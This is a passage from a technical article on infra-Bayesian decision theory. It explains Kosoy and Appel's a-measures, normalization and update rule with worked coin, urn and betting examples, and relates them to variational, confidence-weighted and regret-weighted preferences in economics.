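and the right-hand side is exactly what the new pair gives f. (With infinitely many outcomes f′ may not be continuous, but continuous functions come close enough.) The new pair therefore never undercuts the set's worst-case values, and an upper-complete set contains every such pair. So (m, b) was not minimal.

The recipe turns (−0.5, 1, 0.5) into (0, 1, 0), which represents certainty that the coin lands tails. This pair is not in the set, because it gives a bet on tails a value of 1 rather than 1.5. Adding it would bring the value of every payoff function f down to f(tails), making the agent certain of tails.

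An agent that starts with a credal set and uses the raw update meets the condition automatically, because all its original pairs are a-measures, the raw update turns a-measures into a-measures, and minimal points always belong to the set. Positivity therefore rules out only sets built in another way. Kosoy and Appel also required it because a belief with negative mass may be impossible to normalize. For example, the pair (−1, 0, 1) assigns value 1 to a sure 0 and value 0 to a sure 1.

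### A cap on the scale

If the outcome space has only one outcome, a payoff function is a single number t between 0 and 1, and a measure is a single number λ. The pair (λ, b) gives t the value λt + b, whose graph is a straight line with slope λ and height b at t = 0. A set of pairs gives a family of lines, and its worst-case value at t is the height of the lowest line there.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* begins with this picture, and a reader's posted solutions work through it. At every point, a continuous concave function equals the infimum of the lines above it, because a line can separate any point above the curve from the region underneath. If the function never decreases, none of these lines slopes downward, because a downward line would pass below the curve far enough to the right. If the function never rises faster than t does, none of the lines has a slope greater than 1, because a steeper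 line would pass below the curve far enough to the left.

In the exercises, the payoff t can be any real number, so a downward-sloping line eventually falls below the curve. When t has to stay between 0 and 1, the line 2 − t slopes downward but never falls below √t. It is an sa-measure with negative mass 1, but it isn't minimal, because the horizontal line at height 1 fits between it and the curve. With t limited to this range, minimality rules out downward slopes instead.

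Boundedness, the other condition that Kosoy and Appel considered, requires the scale of every minimal point to be at most some fixed number K. For a credal set K is 1, and this bound still holds after the raw update, which only removes mass. Boundedness limits how sharply the agent's valuations respond to payoffs. If two payoff functions differ by at most d on every outcome, their values at each minimal point differ by at most K × d, and so do their worst-case values. Kosoy and Appel also prove the converse for sets that satisfy the other conditions, which was the hardest part of their proofs about these sets.

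If the scales of the minimal points are at most K, their constants are bounded too. Let (λμ, b) be one minimal point, with μ a probability distribution. It gives every payoff function at most λ + b, which is at most K + b. An a-measure with a constant above K + b gives every payoff function more than that, so (λμ, b) lies below it and it is not minimal. Therefore, if the scales of the minimal points are bounded, the minimal points all lie in a compact set (Proposition 5).

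### The square root of a payoff

Suppose that an agent facing a single outcome values a payoff of t at √t. The function √t is concave, never decreases, and is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. Its set consists of all lines that lie on or above the curve between 0 and 1, which for a given slope λ means that the constant must be at least the largest value of √t − λt. If λ is at least 1/2, that largest value occurs at t = 1/(4λ²) and equals 1/(4λ). The minimal points are therefore

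(λ, 1/(4λ)) for every λ of at least 1/2

Each is a tangent to the curve.

| Scale λ | Constant 1/(4λ) | Payoff where the line touches the curve | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

For slopes below 1/2, the lowest line that stays above the curve has height 1 at t = 1. The line (1/2, 1/2) lies below all of these lines between 0 and 1, so none of them is minimal.

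The scales have no upper bound. A payoff of 0.0001 has a value a hundred times its size, and for smaller payoffs the multiple is larger still. At t = 0 the worst-case value is 0, but no pair in the set attains it, because the constants get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

Kosoy and Appel treat boundedness as a convenience and require the weaker condition that the worst-case value be uniformly continuous in f. This means that for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ, the same for all payoff functions, such that any two payoff functions within δ of each other on every outcome have worst-case values within ε of each other. The square root satisfies this condition with δ = ε², since √s and √t never differ by more than √|s − t|.

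With finitely many outcomes, uniform continuity follows from a standard theorem about concave functions on polytopes, but with infinitely many it can fail. Suppose the outcomes are a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … and its limit, and an agent values a payoff function f at the lowest of f(x₁), the square root of f(x₂), the cube root of f(x₃), and so on. If f is 0 at x₇₀₀ and 1 everywhere else, its value is 0. Raising f(x₇₀₀) to 0.001 raises the value to about 0.99. Further along the sequence, an even smaller change has the same effect, so no single δ works for every payoff function.

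### What is lost without the cap

One reason to prefer the weaker condition is that sequences of bounded beliefs can have unbounded limits. The distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the worst-case values they assign to the same payoff function. For each positive whole number n, the smaller of √t and nt is a concave function whose minimal points have scales of at most n. It never differs from √t by more than 1/(4n), so these beliefs converge to the square root, whose minimal points have unbounded scales. Such limits preserve uniform continuity, so the limit still counts as a belief under the weaker condition.

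A prior over infinitely many hypotheses, each with its own set, raises the same problem. Suppose hypothesis i values a payoff of t at the lower of 4^i × t and 1, and has prior probability 1/2^i. (A scale above 1 can arise when the agent rescales its pairs after an unlikely observation.) Each hypothesis has a cap, but the mixture has none, because at payoffs of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on its value is 3√t − 2t, which, like √t, gets steeper without limit as t approaches 0. Kosoy and Appel show that a mixture of beliefs that meet the weaker condition always meets it too. To guarantee a cap as well, they require the sum of the hypotheses' caps, weighted by their prior probabilities, to be finite.

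The main drawback of giving up the cap is that an update may no longer produce a closed set. Suppose an agent believes that a coin is fair but values whatever tails pays by its square root, so that f is worth half of f(heads) plus half of √f(tails). Its minimal points have mass 1/2 on heads, mass λ/2 on tails and a constant of 1/(8λ). If the coin lands heads and tails would have paid nothing, the raw update deletes the mass on tails and leaves the points (1/2, 0, 1/(8λ)). As λ grows, these approach (1/2, 0, 0) but never reach it, so the agent has to add this limit to put the set back in standard form. Adding it changes no worst-case value. With a cap on the scale, the agent can skip this step.

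The cap later returned as part of the definition. *LBIT Proofs 6*, a collection of proofs for a version of the theory in which payoffs may be negative or larger than 1, requires the measures in an infradistribution (Kosoy and Appel's name for a belief that meets all their conditions) to lie in a compact set, so their total mass has a maximum. It also proves that limits of such beliefs keep this property. The square root is not a counterexample, because allowing negative payoffs rules it out. Its minimal points give a payoff of −1 the value −λ + 1/(4λ), which falls without limit as λ grows. The beliefs that approached it when payoffs had to be between 0 and 1 no longer converge either, since the nth one gives a payoff of −1 the value −n.

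## Normalization and the full update rule

After the raw update, the set's worst-case values usually no longer run from 0 to 1. In the coin example with the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS, an agent that would have said "tails" on tails has two a-measures left after heads, both with scale 0.5, and constants of 0.5 and 0.25. The worst-case value is now 0.25 for a payoff of 0 on every outcome and 0.75 for a payoff of 1 on every outcome. A Bayesian has a similar problem after deleting the outcomes that an observation ruled out, because the remaining probabilities sum to less than 1. The Bayesian solves it by dividing them by their total. The second step of Kosoy and Appel's update similarly normalizes the set, but it has to correct the value of 0 as well as the value of 1.

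### The last condition

Every probability distribution gives the payoff 0 an expected value of 0 and the payoff 1 an expected value of 1. Normalization requires the same of the worst-case values:

E_B(0) = 0 and E_B(1) = 1

Under a pair (λμ, b), the payoff 0 has value b and the payoff 1 has value λ + b. The first equation therefore means that the constants of the minimal points come arbitrarily close to 0, and the second means that the smallest sum of scale and constant is 1. Every credal set is normalized, since its members all have scale 1 and constant 0. The set for an agent that values a payoff t at √t is also normalized. Its minimal points are (λ, 1/(4λ)) for λ ≥ 1/2. Their constants come arbitrarily close to 0 as λ grows, and the sum λ + 1/(4λ) is smallest at λ = 1/2, where it is 1.

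Normalization completes Kosoy and Appel's definition of an infradistribution, which has seven conditions.

| Condition on the set | Effect on the worst-case values |
|---|---|
| Nonempty | There is a lowest value to speak of |
| Closed | None |
| Convex | None |
| Upper complete | None |
| Every minimal point is an a-measure | Raising a payoff never lowers the value |
| The worst-case value is uniformly continuous in f | Small changes in payoffs have small effects, with one tolerance for all payoff functions |
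| Normalized | The payoff 0 is worth 0, and the payoff 1 is worth 1 |

Closure, convexity and upper completeness only select one set from each group of sets that represent the same belief, while the last three conditions exclude some beliefs. Kosoy and Appel call a set that meets every condition except normalization an inframeasure. A bounded infradistribution is an infradistribution with a cap on the scales of its minimal points.

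The conditions can also be stated without mentioning sets. Kosoy and Appel prove that a rule assigning a number to each payoff function gives the worst-case values of an infradistribution exactly when it has the three properties at the bottom of the table and is concave, which means that the value of a blend of two payoff functions is at least the same blend of their values. The rule also determines the infradistribution uniquely. An ordinary probability distribution meets the same requirements, and the only difference is that the value of a blend always equals the blend of the values, while under an infradistribution it can be higher.

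### Rescaling a set

To normalize an inframeasure B, the agent subtracts E_B(0) from every constant and then divides both parts of every pair by D = E_B(1) − E_B(0):

(m, b) → (m / D, (b − E_B(0)) / D)

The subtraction lowers the constants as far as it can without making the constant of any minimal point negative. Every other member is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, so it also remains an sa-measure. Each member's value for f changes by the same shift and the same factor, and so does the minimum:

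new value of f = (E_B(f) − E_B(0)) / D

Because D is positive, rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its payoff functions, so the update remains dynamically consistent. If the difference in value between f and g equaled the difference between two other payoff functions before rescaling, it still does afterward. Economists rescale utility functions in the same way to make the worst option score 0 and the best score 1.

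For the coin after heads, E_B(0) is 0.25 and D is 0.5. The two a-measures become

- scale 1 and constant 0.5 in COPY
- scale 1 and constant 0 in REVERSE HEADS

The worst-case value of saying "tails" stays at 0.5, while that of saying "heads" falls from 0.25 to 0. If the agent can randomize, its best choice is still to say "heads" with probability 0.25, and the value of that choice rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

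The constant of 0.5 makes a payoff of 1 on every outcome worth 1.5 in COPY, although its worst-case value is 1. An agent that would have said "heads" on tails starts from constants of 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Its D is also 0.5, so after rescaling REVERSE HEADS has the constant of 0.5, and the agent says "heads". Rescaling removes what the constants share but not the difference between them, and the choice depends on that difference.

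### When nothing is at stake

The rescaling fails if E_B(1) equals E_B(0), because it would require dividing by 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that this happens exactly when the set has only one minimal point and that point has the form (0, b), where the measure is zero (Proposition 6).

If (0, b) is the only minimal point, every payoff function is worth b, including 0 and 1. Conversely, suppose E_B(0) = E_B(1), and take a minimal point (λμ, b) with the smallest λ + b, so that E_B(1) = λ + b. If λ were positive, E_B(1) would exceed b, which is at least E_B(0), contradicting the assumption. So the point is (0, b), and b is the lowest constant in the set. Any other a-measure in the set has a constant of at least b, so it is (0, b) plus a nonzero a-measure and therefore not minimal.

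The agent then has no reason to prefer one option over another. Conditioning fails in the same way for a Bayesian who observes an event of probability 0, since that too leaves a measure with no mass. But an infra-Bayesian agent can reach this state after an observation it thought quite possible.

In the three-colour urn example, suppose the agent's plan pays nothing on red or yellow, and the agent learns that the drawn ball is black. The raw update leaves a mass of q on black, where q can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and a constant of 0. The pair with q = 0 lies below all the others, so every payment on black has a worst-case value of 0. The least favourable urn has no black balls, so the agent earns nothing there whatever it chooses. It is therefore indifferent between receiving 1 and receiving nothing, even though it knows the ball is black.

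Any positive payoff on yellow prevents the failure. If yellow would have paid 0.01, a payment of k on black is worth 2/3 of k or of 0.01, whichever is smaller. The agent now prefers a payment of 0.01 to none, but is indifferent between 0.01 and 1. Above 0.01, its worst case is the urn with no black balls, where a larger payment on black earns nothing. Rescaling turns the values into 100k, up to a maximum of 1, so it can raise a cap on the scales considerably, here to 100.

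### The complete update

The complete update is the raw update on an event E followed by the rescaling. Write B for the old set and g for the payoffs that the agent's plan would have earned outside E. After the raw update, the agent does two things to each pair:

1. It subtracts E_B(0 on E, g off E) from the constant.
2. It divides the measure and the constant by V = E_B(1 on E, g off E) − E_B(0 on E, g off E).

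If the scales have no cap, the agent may also have to add limit points to close the set. The new worst-case value of a payoff function f on E is

[E_B(f on E, g off E) − E_B(0 on E, g off E)] / V

Multiplying by V and adding back the subtracted term gives

E_B(f on E, g off E) = E_B(0 on E, g off E) + V × (new value of f)

An agent that stores V and the subtracted term can therefore still work out what its whole plan was worth at the outset.

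Kosoy and Appel call V the probability of E relative to g, but note that the name fits only in some cases. V is the difference between the best and the worst the agent could do inside E, measured before the observation and with its utility outside E held fixed.

For a credal set, the value at stake always lies between the lowest and the highest probability that any member gives to E. It equals the shared probability if all members agree, as the two environments do about heads. If the plan pays a constant amount y outside E, the exact formula is

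V = (1 − y) × (lowest probability of E) + y × (highest probability of E)

Under a member that gives E probability s, the payoff that is 1 on E and y elsewhere has expected value y + (1 − y)s, which is smallest for the lowest s. The payoff that is 0 on E and y elsewhere has expected value y(1 − s), which is smallest for the highest s. Subtracting the second minimum from the first gives the formula. The update of a credal set can therefore fail only if some member gives E probability 0.

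In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. The subtracted term is always 0, because one possible urn has no yellow balls.

| Payoff on yellow | Value at stake in "not yellow" | Bet on red, raw | Bet on black, raw | Bet on red, rescaled | Bet on black, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

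If yellow pays 0, the rescaled belief is the same as certainty that the ball is red. This is an unreasonable estimate of the ball's colour, since the urn may hold twice as many black balls as red ones. The belief is correct only as a guide to completing a plan that earns nothing on yellow.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

If B contains a single distribution μ, the payoffs outside E contribute the same amount to every term, so they cancel. The numerator becomes the sum of μ(x)f(x) over x in E, and V becomes μ(E). The result is the ordinary conditional expected value of f given E, whatever g is.

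*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a Bayesian agent with an infra-Bayesian one whose program applies the raw update and then rescales. Both agents played four versions of a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of a reward. The infra-Bayesian agent had one a-measure, built from the same grid of possible chances that the Bayesian agent used. When both agents used the same random numbers, their choices and losses were identical. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment only tests whether the program implements the rule correctly.

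The raw update is also linear, which helps the program. It turns the average of two pairs into the average of the two updated pairs, so it creates no new corners. Aryal and colleagues therefore store only the corners among the minimal points and update each of them. An update may make some corners redundant. In the urn, for example, only the pair with 60 black balls still matters when yellow pays 1. Keeping the redundant corners takes some computation but changes no value. The method is practical because the problems are small, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses.

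### Two updates in a row

An agent that learns E and then a narrower event F gets the same infradistribution as one that learns F directly, provided it uses the same g throughout. The raw updates already have this property. Normalizing after the first update doesn't change the result, because it shifts and scales all values equally, and the second normalization cancels both changes.

The values at stake multiply, just as probabilities do:

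V(F) = V(E) × V(F after updating on E)

With yellow and red both paying 0, the value at stake in "not yellow" is 1/3. The agent then behaves as if it were certain the ball is red, so the value at stake in "black" is 0, and the product of the two values is 0. The update fails in the same way if someone tells the agent directly that the ball is black.

If the agent changes its payoffs between the two observations, one update can still replace both, provided it uses the old payoffs on the outcomes the first observation ruled out and the new payoffs on the outcomes only the second ruled out.

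### Uncertain evidence

Because the combined payoff function has to be continuous, the agent cannot update on every event. For example, if the outcome is a temperature, the function may jump at 20 degrees, so the agent cannot in general update on "at least 20 degrees". Kosoy and Appel wanted a more general rule.

They replace the event by a likelihood function L, a continuous function that gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that each outcome would have produced the observation. The combined payoff function is then

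L(x) f(x) + (1 − L(x)) g(x)

where g(x) is what the agent would have earned in outcome x without making the observation. The raw update multiplies the mass on each outcome by L(x) and adds Σ m(x)(1 − L(x)) g(x) to the constant. The rescaling works as before, using this combination in place of "f on E, g off E". An event is the special case in which L is 1 inside E and 0 outside it. The general rule also follows from that case. The agent adds to each outcome a record of whether it made the observation, which it did with probability L(x), and updates on the event that it did.

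The coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A witness always reports heads when the coin lands heads, and reports heads half the time when it lands tails. The witness reports heads. If the witness had reported tails, the agent's plan would have yielded 1. The two extreme members of the credal set change as follows.

| Chance of heads | Mass on heads, raw | Mass on tails, raw | Constant, raw | Mass on heads, rescaled | Mass on tails, rescaled | Constant, rescaled |
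|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

The value at stake is 0.85, the highest probability that any member gave to the report. Before the report, with nothing else in the plan, a bet on heads was worth 0.4 and a bet on tails 0.3. They are now worth about 0.65 and 0.18. When L takes values between 0 and 1, the agent also has to take the upper completion again after the update. It can skip this step for an event that causes no jumps.

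### Updating a prior over several sets

An agent that assigns prior probabilities to several infradistributions, as rival hypotheses, combines them into one set by taking one pair from each, in every possible way, and averaging the pairs with the prior probabilities as weights. Since the pairs are chosen independently, the worst-case value under the mixture is the average of the worst-case values under the hypotheses. Under Knightian uncertainty between hypotheses, the agent has no weights and instead takes the lowest value that any hypothesis gives.

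Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 6 states that updating the mixture gives the same result as updating each hypothesis separately and then mixing them with new weights:

new weight of hypothesis i = (prior weight of i) × V_i / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

V_i is the value at stake in the observation according to hypothesis i. The theorem holds because the numerator and the divisor in the formula for the updated value are both differences of worst-case values, so under the mixture they are weighted averages over the hypotheses. The numerator for hypothesis i is V_i times its own updated value, which produces the new weights. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, V_i is the probability that hypothesis i gave to the observation, and the theorem is Bayes' rule.

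Suppose an agent gives prior weight 0.9 to the usual urn, with an unknown mix of black and yellow, and 0.1 to an urn with 30 balls of each colour. Drawing red pays 0.

| Announcement | Payoff on yellow | Value at stake, unknown mix | Value at stake, equal mix | New weight of unknown mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |
| "Not yellow" | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.93 |
| "Black" | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
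| "Black" | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.95 |

In the third row, the unknown mix drops out. On its own it would have left the agent indifferent to everything, but the agent now relies only on the equal mix and again prefers a larger payment on black to a smaller one. Kosoy and Appel consider this an advantage, because an agent with a broad enough prior keeps some motivation after a surprising observation, as long as its choices still matter under at least one of its hypotheses.

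The table also shows that the new weights are far from being measures of evidence. Announcing "not yellow" raises the weight of the unknown mix if yellow pays 1 and lowers it if yellow pays 0. In the third row, the hypothesis that drops out allows as many as two balls in three to be black. It loses its weight because the agent's choice cannot improve the worst case under that hypothesis. A later observation cannot bring it back while the agent keeps the same g, because the values at stake multiply and one of them is 0.

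A reader of the 2020 posts raised the case of a gambler who is choosing between slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. Appel replied that if the gambler gives a probability of 5% to a hypothesis under which anything can happen, including the meteor, every action has the same value under that hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the choice. The same would be true of a hypothesis under which a meteor of bliss makes everything wonderful. The reader objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would still be worth a little if the meteor were coming.

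Appel accepted that such a hypothesis keeps some influence, but only in proportion to the difference that the gambler's actions make under it. Suppose that phoning one's parents raises the value by 0.02 if the meteor is coming and lowers it by 0.0005 otherwise. The expected gain of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 exceeds the expected loss of 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.000475, so the gambler should phone. If the call lowers the value by 0.01 otherwise, the gambler should keep playing. Appel conceded the reader's point for a gambler whose uncertainty about the meteor is Knightian. Without the 5% probability, the meteor is the worst case for every action, and the gambler will spend the time on goodbyes.

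## What these sets say that a credal set cannot

An infradistribution represents the same belief as a credal set exactly when all its minimal points have scale 1 and constant 0. Kosoy and Appel call such infradistributions crisp. Every member of a credal set is a minimal point of this kind. Conversely, if all of an infradistribution's minimal points are of this kind, its worst-case values are the lowest expected values over a set of probability distributions, and the closed convex hull of that set is a credal set with the same values.

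If an infradistribution has only one minimal point (λμ, b), normalization gives λ = 1 and b = 0, so the belief is the ordinary distribution μ. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions.

Crisp beliefs have a simple signature in behaviour. As long as all payoffs stay between 0 and 1,

E_B(a × f + c) = a × E_B(f) + c

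for any nonnegative number a and any sure amount c. Multiplying every payoff by a multiplies the value by a because the constants are 0, and adding c to every payoff adds c to the value because the scales are 1. Other infradistributions can break either half of this rule.

### A moderate bet

Suppose an agent has half a dollar, values money linearly, and may stake any part of it at even odds on one of two outcomes, 0 and 1. If its belief is a credal set, the worst-case value of staking z on an outcome is 0.5 plus z times the worst-case expected gain per dollar staked. The agent should therefore stake everything if that gain is positive for one of the outcomes and nothing if it is negative for both, and an intermediate stake is never better than both of these options.

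Kosoy made this point in 2021 to Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the 2020 posts for his AI alignment newsletter, and gave an example of a belief that does recommend a moderate stake. The belief is a set with corners (3δ0, 0) and (δ1, 0), where δ0 and δ1 are the distributions that make outcomes 0 and 1 certain. It values f at the lower of 3 × f(0) and f(1).

| Stake on outcome 1 | Payoff on outcome 0 | Payoff on outcome 1 | Value under (3δ0, 0) | Value under (δ1, 0) | Worst case, Kosoy's set | Worst case, credal set of δ0 and δ1 |
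|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best stake is 0.25, with a value of 0.75. An agent with the credal set of δ0, δ1 and their averages does best not to bet, because any stake lowers the payoff on one of the outcomes.

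An update can produce Kosoy's set. Suppose an agent's credal set has two corners. One gives an observation probability 0.9 and makes outcome 0 certain to follow. The other gives it probability 0.3 and makes outcome 1 certain to follow. If the agent's plan pays nothing without the observation, the raw update leaves mass 0.9 on outcome 0 in one pair and 0.3 on outcome 1 in the other. Normalization divides both by 0.3, which gives (3δ0, 0) and (δ1, 0). The agent then stakes half its money on outcome 1, although the observation was three times as likely under the corner that leads to outcome 0.

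If the plan pays 1 when the observation does not occur, the same evidence leads to the opposite bet. The constants are now 0.1 and 0.7, and after normalization the pairs are (δ0, 0) and (δ1/3, 2/3). The best stake is again 0.25, worth 0.75, but it is now on outcome 0.

### What the set promises

Shah had asked whether an infradistribution describes the world or only an attitude to risk. He imagined a sequence in which a fair coin determines every even bit and another agent chooses the odd ones, perhaps with a slight leaning towards 1. A risk-averse person might bet a little on the odd bits being 1. Someone whose beliefs are meant to reflect reality might have Knightian uncertainty about those bits and never bet on them. Kosoy's example showed that the small bet can be optimal under a set of a-measures, but Shah still had doubts. He thought that something in reality should determine an agent's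 set, and here the set seemed to come from the behaviour it was meant to explain.

A credal set guarantees its worst-case value if the true distribution is a member. According to Kosoy, a general infradistribution also guarantees a minimum, but that minimum varies with the true distribution. She suggested thinking of an infradistribution as a fuzzy property, which distributions can have to different degrees.

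The promise follows from the definition of the worst-case value. Suppose that μ is the true distribution and that B contains a pair (λμ, b) with λ greater than 0. The value of f under this pair cannot be below the minimum over B, so λμ(f) + b ≥ E_B(f), and therefore

μ(f) ≥ (E_B(f) − b) / λ

With scale 1 and constant 0, the guarantee is the same as a credal set's. A larger constant or scale weakens it.

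Kosoy's set gives the stake of 0.25 a value of 0.75. If outcome 0 is certain, the pair (3δ0, 0) guarantees 0.75 / 3 = 0.25, which is what the bet pays. If outcome 1 is certain, the guarantee is 0.75, which is again what the bet pays. If outcome 1 has probability p, the matching pair in the set has scale 3 / (1 + 2p), so the guarantee is 0.25 + 0.5p, which equals the bet's expected payoff.

| Chance of outcome 1 | Scale | Guarantee, stake of 0.25 | Expected payoff, stake of 0.25 | Guarantee, no bet | Expected payoff, no bet |
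|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since λ and b do not depend on the agent's choice, the option with the highest worst-case value has the best guarantee under every distribution at once, though it may not have the best payoff under each one. For example, if outcome 0 is certain, the agent would do better not to bet.

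The same bet results from requiring a payoff of at least t/3 if outcome 0 occurs and at least t if outcome 1 occurs, then making t as large as possible. At even odds the two payoffs add up to 1, so the largest t is 0.75. Kosoy told Shah of an unpublished theorem that extends this to almost any guarantee one might want. It starts from a series of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum payoff for every environment. Under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian belief whose maximin policy is the one that meets the strictest achievable requirement.

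This does not fully answer Shah. A credal set can be wrong, because the true distribution may lie outside it, but the inequality can never fail. The upper completion contains a pair for every distribution, provided the constant is large enough, so there is some guarantee, however weak, under every distribution. This holds even for credal sets. If the agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7 and the true chance is 0.8, the completed set contains that distribution with a constant of 0.1, and the expected payoff is at least E_B(f) − 0.1. The facts therefore cannot refute a general set or determine which guarantee to want.

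### Distributions with a cost

Economists had attached numbers to the members of such sets before 2020. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterize agents who rank options by

the lowest value of (expected utility under μ) + c(μ)

where c(μ) is a cost for each distribution μ. In these variational preferences, the cost is never negative, and a distribution with a high cost rarely determines the minimum. Each distribution with a finite cost corresponds to the a-measure (μ, c(μ)), so the cost is the constant of a pair with scale 1. The lowest cost has to be 0, which is also what normalization requires. If c is 0 on a credal set and infinite elsewhere, the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin. The family also includes the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, common in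 macroeconomics and finance, in which the cost measures how far a distribution departs from a reference model.

Several cost functions can describe the same preferences if utility is bounded, just as several sets of pairs can represent the same belief. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, prove that there is a smallest and a largest such function. The smallest cost of μ is the largest amount by which the agent's value for an option exceeds the option's expected utility under μ. The same formula gives the lowest constant that μ can have in a completed set. For the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, the distribution that gives heads a chance of 0.8 has a smallest cost of 0.1 and an infinite largest cost. The smallest cost function therefore gives the edge of the upper completion at scale 1, and the largest omits the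 points that completion added.

### Distributions with a weight

Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2009, use a different number. Their agent has a degree of confidence φ(μ) between 0 and 1 in each distribution, discards those below a threshold, and ranks options by

the lowest value of (expected utility under μ) / φ(μ)

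The worst possible consequence has utility 0. A distribution μ with confidence φ(μ) corresponds to the a-measure (μ / φ(μ), 0), which has scale 1 / φ(μ) and no constant. Low confidence gives a distribution a large scale, so it determines the minimum only if it gives the option a very low expected utility. The threshold limits the scale, as in a bounded infradistribution.

For Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, Chateauneuf and Faro suggest a confidence of 4r(1 − r) in a chance r of red. Confidence is 1 when r is 1/2 and falls to 0 when r is 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the agent keeps the chances from 0.25 to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and so is the same bet on black. A maximin agent with the same range of chances values each bet at 1/4. Both agents prefer an urn known to hold an even mix, where each bet is worth 1/2. Chateauneuf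 and Faro prove that their agent is always less averse to uncertainty than a maximin agent who treats all the distributions above the threshold alike.

A single bet cannot show whether a belief changes the weight on an outcome or adds a constant term. In Kosoy's set, we can keep the corner (δ1, 0) and replace (3δ0, 0) with (δ0, 0.5) or (δ0/3, 2/3). An agent with half a dollar still stakes 0.25 on outcome 1 and values the bet at 0.75. With slightly more or less money, the three beliefs lead to different stakes and values.

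| Pair for outcome 0 | Guarantee if outcome 0 is certain | Best stake with 0.4 | Best stake with 0.5 | Best stake with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3δ0, 0) | E_B(f) / 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| (δ0, 0.5) | E_B(f) − 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (δ0/3, 2/3) | 3 × E_B(f) − 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

With a weight alone, the agent stakes half of what it has. With a cost alone, it stakes a fixed amount. With the last pair, it stakes half the difference between what it has and the maximum payoff of 1, so it bets less as it gets richer. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, generalizes maximin and variational preferences to agents who become more willing to bear uncertainty as their wealth grows. The agent with a weight alone behaves this way. With the last pair, the agent becomes less willing as its wealth grows, so its preferences fall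 outside Xue's class and the two families that class includes.

An agent that starts with a credal set and updates cannot choose which of these families it will end up in. If all members of the set assigned the observation the same probability, every scale is 1 after normalization, as in variational preferences. If the agent's plan yields zero utility when the observation does not occur, every constant is 0, as in confidence preferences. For most other observations and plans, both the scales and the constants are unequal. An agent that keeps updating therefore needs the general pair, which adds a scale to the variational model and a constant to the confidence model.

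### Weights on regret

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an update rule, noting that Chateauneuf and Faro had not considered how the weights should change with new information. Their weights also lie between 0 and 1, but each weight multiplies an expected regret. Regret on an outcome is the best payoff available there minus the payoff the agent gets, and expected regret is its average over outcomes. The agent chooses the option whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. After an observation, the agent conditions each distribution on it, multiplies the distribution's weight by the probability the distribution gave the observation, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

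In one example, a robot falls down the stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake broke or ten did, and the robot has no probabilities for the two hypotheses. It can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check. A passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this was 0.9 if one cupcake broke and about 0.35 if ten did, so the second hypothesis now has a weight of about 0.39, relative to 1 for the first.

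| Option | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Largest regret before the report | Largest weighted regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,900 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Before the report, the robot would have checked, but after it the robot continues. Conditioning each hypothesis separately would leave the regret under each unchanged, even if the passer-by had vouched for 990 cupcakes.

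Weighted regret is a special case of the pair. Suppose that on every outcome some available option pays 1. The regret of f under μ is then 1 − μ(f). With a weight of α, minimizing α × (1 − μ(f)) is the same as maximizing 1 minus this amount, which is

αμ(f) + (1 − α)

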